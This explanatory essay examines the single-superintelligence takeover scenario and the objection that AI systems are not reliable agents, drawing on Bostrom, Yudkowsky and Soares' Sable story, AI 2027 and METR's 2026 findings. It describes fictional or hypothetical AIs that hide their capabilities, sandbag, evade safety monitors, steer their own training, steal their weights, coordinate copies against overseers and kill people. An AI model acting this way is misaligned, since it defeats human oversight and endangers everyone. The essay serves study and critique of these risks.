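# Takeover by a single superintelligent AI, and the objection that AI systems are not reliable agents

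## How is a single superintelligent AI supposed to take over the world?

In the study of catastrophic risks, takeover by a single superintelligent AI is a scenario in which one AI system improves very fast, leaves every rival far behind, and uses its advantage to take control of the world from humans, who cannot win it back. The mathematician I. J. Good published the first half of this idea in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the full scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retold it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Some critics object that minds, including AI systems, do not reliably pursue goals, and that their successes owe much to luck or to habits that work only in familiar conditions.

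In this dispute, a superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including proving theorems, designing drugs and negotiating treaties. A chess engine does not qualify, because it can beat every human player but cannot plan a holiday.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose a model finds a way to train its successor in half the time, and the successor finds a further speedup that the first model would have missed. If every round shortens the next, progress keeps accelerating. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days to months, too fast for people to respond. *AI Takeoff*, a reference article on the term, gives a range that starts at minutes. In a hard takeoff, a laboratory's best system might match an ordinary engineer in March and outclass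 every living scientist in May, which would leave too little time for most legislatures to pass a law.

A decisive lead, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", is an advantage large enough to overpower all rivals. He imagines a country so far ahead in technology that it can disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. He contrasts this with the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, which was a large lead, but conquering the world with it would have meant a nuclear war.

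An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, and finds another way when one is blocked. A courier who takes the ferry after finding the bridge closed is an agent, but a conveyor belt that stops delivering parcels when it jams is not. Software can be extremely good at its job without being an agent. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of a self-driving program, which will never decide to drive to a chess club and ask for lessons because it only handles driving tasks.

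Finally, a misaligned AI has aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. A minor example would be a coding assistant that deletes a program's tests when a user asks it to make the program pass them.

### From Good to Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

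Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was not writing a warning. His argument is only about the machine's ability. It gives no reason to expect the machine to pursue any goal, and it leaves open how much each generation improves on the last and how long each improvement takes.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote in the 2000s about how fast an AI might improve. His main argument was that people improve their tools, knowledge and research methods, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that does its thinking. Computers had improved at a steady exponential rate with human researchers of fixed ability doing the work, and Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if the rate stayed the same once the improving computers did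 the research themselves. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated the likelihood of a hard takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts, and they debated it again live in June 2011. MIRI later collected the material as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, "foom" being their nickname for such a takeoff.

By then the people around Yudkowsky were treating Good's idea mainly as a danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion and describes their institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it. Salamon (2011) wrote that when such an AI improves itself, "it improves the thing that does the improving." She thought the range of cases without a fairly rapid takeoff was comparatively small, though not negligible. She then discussed AIs as optimisers, meaning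 systems that steer the world towards some result. Self-improvement explains how a machine could get smarter, but explaining why it would take over also requires a claim about optimisation, which needs its own arguments.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom joins the two parts into a sequence, beginning with six abilities that would most help an AI gain control. He calls them superpowers: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and making money. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, points out in *Superintelligence 8* (2014) that these are relative. An AI has the technology-research superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined research ability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one system can hold a given superpower at a time. The speed of takeoff matters so much to Bostrom because a fast rise makes it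 likely that one project gains these superpowers while everyone else is still far behind.

In the first phase, pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, though human programmers still do most of the work. The AI must be good at AI research, which probably means being good at mathematics and programming, but it doesn't need social skills or ambitions.

The second phase, recursive self-improvement, starts when the system becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Grace lists the milestones on Bostrom's growth curve in *Superintelligence 6*: a "crossover", where most of the inputs to further progress come from the AI itself, then a single system as capable as all of human civilisation, then strong superintelligence. Growth accelerates only if each improvement helps with the next by more than the remaining problems get harder, a condition that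 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines mathematically. Skill at AI research also has to lead to every other skill. Bostrom thinks it would, since a system good enough at building minds can give itself any ability it lacks, including social skills. Even in this phase, the AI does not have to pursue long-term goals of its own. A laboratory could drive the loop by repeatedly asking for a better model and testing the result.

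The third phase, covert preparation, demands much more. The AI now has long-term goals and draws up a robust plan for reaching them. It hides how capable it has become and acts cooperative and docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to release it or escapes through a security flaw. It gathers money and computing power. It also needs some way to act on the physical world, though Bostrom thinks one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough. Bostrom calls the end of this good behaviour the "treacherous turn". MIRI's outline, *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, describes the same order of events, with a superintelligence that gives nobody cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed.

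In this phase the AI has to hold one aim steadily, against the wishes of the people who run it, while acting for as long as necessary as if it had a different one. Bostrom also assumes that the AI does not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can see how it would fail. That is a fair assumption if superintelligence includes good judgement about long plans.

Overt implementation comes last, once the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy. The AI might begin by using weapons it had invented and spread in secret to eliminate humans and any of their machines that could resist. Or it might kill people without targeting them, by building so many power stations and factories that it destroys the human habitat within days or weeks. Either way, the AI needs technology good enough to defeat all remaining opposition and then to keep itself running without human workers. Bostrom offers these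 details only as illustrations and warns readers not to fixate on them.

He also explains why an AI might be able to seize power when human conspirators rarely can. Suppose a hundred people hold power and sixty of them plot to disenfranchise the other forty. Each plotter has to wonder whether thirty-five of the sixty will then turn on the remaining twenty-five, and whether twenty of the thirty-five will go on to do the same. This fear gives everyone a reason to keep to the rules. An AI that is "a single unified agent" would not have this problem. But the argument depends on the AI being unified. A modern AI model runs as thousands of instances, or separate copies working at the same time, and if they do not reliably have the same goals, they face the same problem as the human conspirators.

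The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed a different step, from intelligence to power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied, in a review that Grace quotes, that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a man compares to a mouse, and Davis asked what follows if the comparison is more like an elephant and a mouse. This is a good question about raw ability, but it loses some force against an AI that can do research, since most human power over nature has come from research.

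### The 2025 version: Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of their book to a story about an AI called Sable, which a fictional company, Galvanic, has just finished training. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that AI models run on, and gives it hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in that time, if each thought counts as one word.

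During the night, Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's safety monitors fail to recognise. The company had checked the monitors only against older models. Sable works out that Galvanic will use its correct answers for further training, and that this training will strengthen whatever thoughts led to those answers. So it fills its reasoning with thoughts it wants later copies of itself to have. It proves a few modest theorems but avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, because that would draw attention.

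Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies start to coordinate, and one of them steals Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from the company. The scenario includes several ways it could do this and doesn't depend on which one works. Soon a copy that nobody knows about is running on 2,000 GPUs and directing the others.

On Bostrom's plan, the intelligence explosion should have happened by now, but Sable cannot yet safely improve itself. It faces its own version of the alignment problem, because more training would make it smarter but would also change what it wants, and it does not understand intelligence well enough to build a better mind by hand. So it spends five months collecting money, human followers, robots and access to biological laboratories. Galvanic is only a few months ahead of its competitors, and Sable spends much of its effort sabotaging them,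 but it cannot reach those that keep their computers off the internet. A pandemic that Sable has engineered then kills a tenth of humanity within six months. The survivors depend on its smaller public model for treatment and on its robots to replace dead workers. Sable improves itself only when it understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself without losing its aims, which SuperSummary's study guide to the book places three years after it left the laboratory. It rapidly becomes superintelligent, and humans then go extinct, possibly as a side effect of industry on a planetary scale.

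The largest change from the older story is the order of events. Bostrom's AI becomes superintelligent and then takes control, whereas Sable has most of the control before it becomes superintelligent. It gets that control with abilities that the book compares, at one point, to those of "a moderately genius human" with time to consider a thousand plans for ten years each. The slow pace is meant to make the story plausible. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a note on the book's website, calls the scenario especially slow and adds that Galvanic could have just told Sable to improve itself, which would have taken the story straight from its opening to its end.

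They also put less weight than Bostrom did on there being only one AI. Their best guess is that some threshold separates today's systems from AIs that can develop their own technologies, and that one system will cross it first. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* compares this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new ones and explodes if it produces 1.02. But they admit that a single AI is also easier to write about, and think a group of AIs working to empower themselves would leave humanity no better off.

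The takeover in the story is slow, so it depends on the AI's persistence. Sable uses a huge number of copies of itself to run thousands of schemes over three years, and it never loses interest, even though most of the schemes fail. The story attributes this to training, where any version of the model that thought "I give up" failed its task, so the training process removed the tendency to think that way. A story cannot show whether training makes real AI systems this persistent.

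In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their scenario is not a prediction, and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path because many paths lead to the same place. They compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where nobody can predict its moves but everybody can predict that it will win. The comparison is apt for skill, but it also assumes that the AI would pursue its goal consistently. Stockfish looks for the winning move on every turn of every game and never switches to another goal partway through. People who doubt that AI systems are reliable agents doubt that they would be this consistent.

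Clara Collier, who reviewed the book, does not accept that the slower version avoids the old reliance on sudden jumps. Collier withdrew the claim that the book depends on foom in the strict sense, but maintains that it still needs a radical break between the first AI of this kind and everything before it. Otherwise people would already have met weaker AIs like Sable and learned from them. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* replies that AI may suddenly become able to outwit us even if its intelligence rises smoothly. That is possible, but it does not fully answer Collier, since a smooth rise should also produce systems that try to outwit us and narrowly fail.

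Most AI safety researchers have abandoned the classic picture. Steven Byrnes, who still defends a version of it, reports in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that his colleagues rate it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He still expects a sudden jump to superintelligence, but his account doesn't rely on AI improving itself. Instead, he expects a new type of AI, which learns more like the brain does, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps zero to thirty person-years of research.

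### The argument as five premises

Without the particular machines and weapons, the scenario rests on these claims:

1. Progress is very fast. AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence before people can respond.
2. One system gets a decisive lead over all rivals, human and artificial.
3. That system is an agent that holds to its goals, over long periods and in unfamiliar conditions.
4. Those goals conflict with human control.
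5. The system's abilities suffice to win against human opposition.

The classic scenario needs all five premises, but other arguments for worrying about AI need fewer. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reconstructs the general case from many conversations with people in the field, in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad by human standards, and systems with bad goals would then probably take control of the future from humans. This version does not need premises 1 and 2, because many AI systems could gain power slowly. Sable's story falls between the two, since it relaxes premise 1 and satisfies premise 2 more through sabotage than through speed.

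Premise 3 gets less attention than its place in the argument deserves. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The review does not list the question of whether the AI would be a steady agent.

Grace argues that a system can tend to bring about some result in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She calls such a system a pseudo-agent, and she thinks every physically possible mind is one to some degree. This contradicts premise 3, at least in the strong form that the scenario uses. It also removes some of the support for premise 4, because the reason to seek control of nearly everything applies specifically to a consistent maximiser, a system that always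 does whatever scores highest by one fixed measure.

The same doubt also applies to premise 5. To win, an AI has to carry out a plan, and a plan with many steps gives an unreliable system many chances to ruin it. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 independent steps, its chance of completing them all is about 37 per cent. With 500 steps, the chance is below 1 per cent. An AI could therefore be brilliant at every task in Bostrom's table of superpowers and still fail to take over.

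The calculation counts only fatal mistakes, so defenders of the scenario can reply that a system can make many mistakes if it notices them and recovers. Sable does not cover its tracks perfectly, but when an intelligence agency detects one of its break-ins, the agency blames foreign hackers. Bostrom's superintelligence, with weapons beyond anything humans could understand or resist, might need only a few steps between deciding to act and becoming unstoppable, so even a rather erratic system could succeed by luck. Sable starts without such weapons and has to keep pursuing its plan for three years while people could still switch it off. Doubts about whether AI systems are reliable agents are therefore a stronger objection to the 2025 story about Sable than to Bostrom's 2014 one.

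## Could one AI pull far ahead of everyone else?

The first two premises of the scenario are that AI progress becomes very fast and that one system gains a decisive lead. Neither requires the AI to be a reliable agent, so the objection about agency does not affect them. A laboratory whose AIs had erratic ideas could still have an intelligence explosion, as long as it tested the ideas and kept the good ones. Whether the premises hold depends on how research works and how closely developers follow one another.

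### A simple model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI does all the research on AI and the number of computer chips is fixed, so progress can come only from software, such as better training methods and better data. Each time software quality doubles, the AI researchers get twice as much done in a month, because the same chips can run twice as many of them. But the next doubling also takes more work, because they have already used the easiest ideas.

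A number called r measures how quickly the ideas run out. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. To double quality once, the researchers have to multiply that total by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and they do the work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

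| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |

When r is 2, the doubling times add up to a little over 20 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely good in less than two years. That cannot happen, so the model must fail before then, but it shows why people argue about r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential at a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

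The starting speed matters too. With r at 2, if the first doubling took one month instead of six, the total would fall to about three and a half months, which would be a hard takeoff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a reason to expect a fast start. ("R&D" is research and development, and Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.) They argue that soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

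Eth and Davidson estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If software quality doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r would be 2. They find that r is probably above 1, meaning that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. They measure research effort only roughly, by the number of human researchers. Those researchers also had more computing power each year to test their ideas, whereas the model assumes that this growth stops. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also from Forethought, does not settle the matter, because by their account both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024).

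The model also leaves out several things that could slow the loop. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. Training a new model can take months, and in the r = 2 case the fourth doubling takes about two months, so a three-month training run would already delay it. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get shorter as the loop goes on. Software must also have some upper limit, and a thousand researchers working in parallel achieve less than a thousand times as much as one. Davidson and Houlden include both limits in their more detailed model. The simple model starts when AI does all the research, and it doesn't predict when that will happen or how many doublings separate such an AI from a superintelligence.

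### The dispute over takeoff speed

People argued about the speed of takeoff for years with almost no data. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights about intelligence, and that its AI could then overtake the world by improving itself. Hanson thought progress comes from a great many small innovations, spread across many firms that copy and trade with each other. He pointed out that farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster without giving the first few farmers or factory owners control of the world.

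Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, took a position between them in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He argued that many people would be trying to build AI that is good at AI research, so somebody would build a mediocre one before anybody built a brilliant one, and the mediocre one would already speed things up. He called this a slow takeoff, although a four-year doubling would be several times faster than any in the history of the world economy. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 Christiano thought that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

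The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that growth runs into bottlenecks, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability. His first point is true in many fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

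But this does not show that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about twenty times in that period while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was nearly 5, a very high return even though ideas got much harder to find. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because chip companies had a growing world economy to pay for new factories, and an AI improving itself on fixed hardware would not have that support.

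### Evidence from inside the companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

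The published evidence for this is a single index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different analytical choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

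METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. There is reason to trust METR, because it took no payment and had the right to disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of its argument.

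The blogger nostalgebraist gives another explanation for the speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024 OpenAI began training models to reason through problems at length, and its scores on the public version of the index started to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar amount. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same one-off benefit later. This fits the public scores well, and it would mean the new pace is not the start of a feedback loop. But it does not explain why METR, which saw the internal records, gives AI most of the credit for the current pace.

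If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, researchers must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten to allow for the easy ideas running out sooner. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated a speedup of about twelve times.

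Although this looks alarming, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. Cotra's assumption about experiments changes the simple model considerably. If doubling the AI workforce makes research only 1.4 times as fast, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, so an r slightly above 1 would not be enough.

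Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes an effect in the other direction, where a moderate rise in benchmark scores has recently brought a large rise in useful research labour. If each doubling of software quality made the AI workforce four times as productive, the threshold would fall back to 1. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because progress has already doubled without hitting a bottleneck. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, and considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before but "far from inevitable".

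Today's models do less well when tested on whole research projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gave (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test covered only one technique, and the models may do better on others. But METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

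The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this will change soon. In two years, AI went from barely solving school competition problems to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel argues that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they value new theories more than settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can find out through a patient search of combinations of known ideas. Epoch's test is a good check on Patel's argument, because the models had to find exactly this sort of well-defined improvement and mostly failed.

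In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI) a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people are still involved. A remark in an interview is also much weaker evidence than METR's eleven weeks of work with a company's internal records.

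*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), published by GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, gathers the arguments for taking the loop seriously. Its many contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites Anthropic's figures, according to which the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions. These figures describe how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much faster the models improve as a result.

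### What forecasters make of it

In November 2026 Patel interviewed two researchers who read this evidence differently. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of an AI takeover, and Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about whether better AI, with a fixed pool of chips and data, could keep speeding up its own improvement through many rounds. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance of this happening within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

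Erdil goes no higher because he thinks the evidence does not support more confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as the large amount of data models need to learn something, will then disappear quickly. The two men agree that even Erdil's odds of 10 to 20 per cent would justify serious preparation. That is a far higher chance of an event this large than most governments plan for.

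Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", now also forecast earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

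METR's assessment was the biggest influence on this forecast, so the forecast is not separate evidence. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to so much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and look for the fault in their model, but reach no firm conclusion. The size of the error is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to doubt the new date, because part of the forecast comes from the same model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate.

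### Does speed produce a single leader?

Even very fast progress would not give one AI a decisive lead if several developers made that progress at the same time. So far the lead has changed hands. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models dominated the public index for a while after their speed-up in 2024, but Anthropic's then caught up and overtook them.

A faster loop could make a lead much harder to close, even if the lead stays the same length in months, because each month contains more progress. At the doubled pace that METR estimates, three months contain as much progress as six did before. In the simple model with r at 2, suppose that one developer is always three months behind another on the same curve. Ten months before the leader's curve reaches infinity, its software is 1.7 times as good as its rival's. With three months to go it is 4 times as good, and with one month to go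 it is 16 times as good, even though the follower has not slowed down. This is how an intelligence explosion could turn "modest AI capability leads into decisive ones", in GovAI's words. If r is 1, the ratio stays at about 1.4, and if r is below 1, the follower gradually catches up.

Public rankings may also understate the lead, because companies keep their strongest models for their own use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might not release its best systems at all, and then nobody outside would know how far ahead it was.

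However, this calculation leaves out how much followers learn from the leader in practice. They hire its staff, read its papers and study its products, and they may also steal from it. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights too. Stealing the weights would close the software gap immediately, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale. Governments might also step in. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict, and a country that expected to lose the race would have strong reasons to stop it first.

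A single leader could emerge, but only if the acceleration lasts through many doublings and the leader keeps its methods and weights secret throughout. Even then, nobody knows how much better the leader's software would have to be for it to overpower a rival with its own AI, army and factories. Hanson's picture of innovations leaking between firms describes the industry quite well today, but it would fit much less well if a year's progress took a month, because ideas would have much less time to leak before they were out of date.

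### When do many copies count as one agent?

The leader in these calculations is a company, but in the takeover scenario it must be an AI. That AI would exist as a very large number of instances, which might not act together.

"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, shows what this might look like. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research with a series of models. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about fifty times as fast as a human and work together as an organization that gets a year's work done every week. OpenBrain asks them to design the next model, Agent-5, to obey the company. But Agent-4 has picked up other aims in training and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. The human researchers can barely follow the work, but a Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind, so OpenBrain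 is under great pressure not to stop.

The story treats the 300,000 copies as a single agent, but having the same weights is not enough to justify this. If a buyer and a seller each used a copy of the same model to negotiate, the copies would work against each other. A thousand copies, each trying to finish its own task or keep itself running, would compete for the same chips.

The copies count as one agent if the group chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects and works around obstacles. In practice, this means that the copies want the same outcome, whichever of them brings it about. "Agent-5 should be loyal to Agent-4" is an aim of this kind, because it does not mention any particular copy. If the company shuts down one copy, another takes over its part of the plan, and a copy will drop its own task or accept deletion when that helps the rest. Bostrom's human conspirators each fear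 that the others will cut them out later, but a copy with this kind of aim has no such fear, since it loses nothing it wants if the others go on without it.

The copies also need to coordinate. They can send messages, but the company may be reading them. They may also be able to coordinate without messages, because each copy can work out what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place. This only works if the copies behave alike, so the premise of a single leader starts to depend on how reliable AI systems are. Suppose each of the 300,000 copies knows the plan and has a one in 100,000 chance of telling a human about it. If those chances are independent, the probability that no copy tells is about 5 per cent.

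A careful plan would involve telling only a few copies and leaving the rest to do ordinary work, which would greatly reduce the risk. Most of the 300,000 copies would then be workers carrying out orders, and the agent would be the small group giving them. In the version of "AI 2027" that ends badly, even AIs with separate origins unite. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart make a deal and build a joint successor. Humans then face a single opponent, although neither side ever gained a decisive lead over the other.

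## Why would a very capable AI act like an agent with a goal?

Copies of an AI can only work together toward an aim if they have aims, and most software has none. A translation program can be excellent without having any preference about whether anybody reads the translation. People who expect a superintelligence to be different usually give four reasons: hard problems require goal-directed thinking, an AI with contradictory preferences would be at a disadvantage, nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power, and companies will build agents because customers want them. People often treat these arguments as one, although they support quite different conclusions.

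### Hard problems require steering

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated this question in a series of written conversations. Ngo thought people could build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do but are much less agentic. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already do many reasoning tasks without seeming to pursue a goal. Ngo also pointed out that humans evolved in conditions that rewarded gaining power over others, whereas a neural network that learns mathematics gets no such reward.

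Yudkowsky thought this misunderstood what problem-solving is. To solve a hard problem, a system has to search an enormous number of possible actions for the few that lead to the right result. When building a vaccine factory within a year, for example, deliveries will arrive late and machines will break, so a successful planner has to choose every step for what it leads to and make sure the steps don't undo each other. Yudkowsky thought any strong planner succeeds by steering towards an outcome in this way, however it works internally. A cat that catches a mouse does a little of this, and an engineer does much more. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, compared a good plan to a laser, which is powerful because all its light is in step.

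Yudkowsky worries that the same skill works for any outcome. He gave the example of training an AI to drive red cars. Somebody could in principle build one that can't drive blue cars, but the first one that training finds will probably drive both. Natural selection favoured people who were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and their descendants built nuclear power stations with much the same brains. Soares added that a plan able to cope with late deliveries and broken machines will, by default, also cope with people who try to stop it.

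One proposed alternative to an agent is a tool AI, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in 2012, using Google Maps as his example. It finds and displays the best route but does nothing to make the driver follow it. Ngo described a more powerful version, which takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes a plan. This planner would reason about outcomes without trying to bring any of them about.

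Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner would be somewhat safer, but thought people greatly overestimate the difference. Someone only has to describe the real world to it as the "hypothetical" situation and connect its output to a program that carries out the plan. Having humans carry out the plan instead helps only if they understand it well enough to notice a harmful step, and the most useful plans are ones humans could not have thought of.

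Ngo's best reply was that a planner can be very good at steering outcomes and still have no goal beyond the question it was given. A plan for a vaccine factory can show great foresight about factories without including any step to control the people who asked for it. He wondered whether training could produce an AI that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating its users. Yudkowsky answered that if the problem is designing molecular machines, 1 per cent is enough to kill everyone. Ngo also imagined an AI that could greatly speed up science but be very bad at conspiracy, because it runs excellent experiments for a few days but forgets what it is doing after a month, having never been trained to keep going that long.

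They also disagreed about which AIs matter. Ngo was thinking of the first systems to surpass humans, which might be only a little less muddled than humans. Yudkowsky thought that minds already start to become less muddled at Einstein's level of intelligence, and that any AI capable of saving the world from other AIs would be well past that level.

By late 2026, as Patel pointed out, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and so far this ability has not come with any visible drive to run the world. Ngo had expected an AI to become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about anything else. But this is only modest evidence for his view, because Yudkowsky had accepted that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns. Yudkowsky thought science would be more dangerous than mathematics, since a scientist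 has to model the real world and plan experiments in it.

### Contradictory preferences cost money

Suppose an AI prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and will always pay one cent to swap its drink for one it prefers. It starts with a cup of tea and a dollar. A trader offers it coffee for the tea and a cent, then cocoa for the coffee and a cent, then tea for the cocoa and a cent. The AI now has its tea back and 97 cents. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it has a cup of tea and one cent. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

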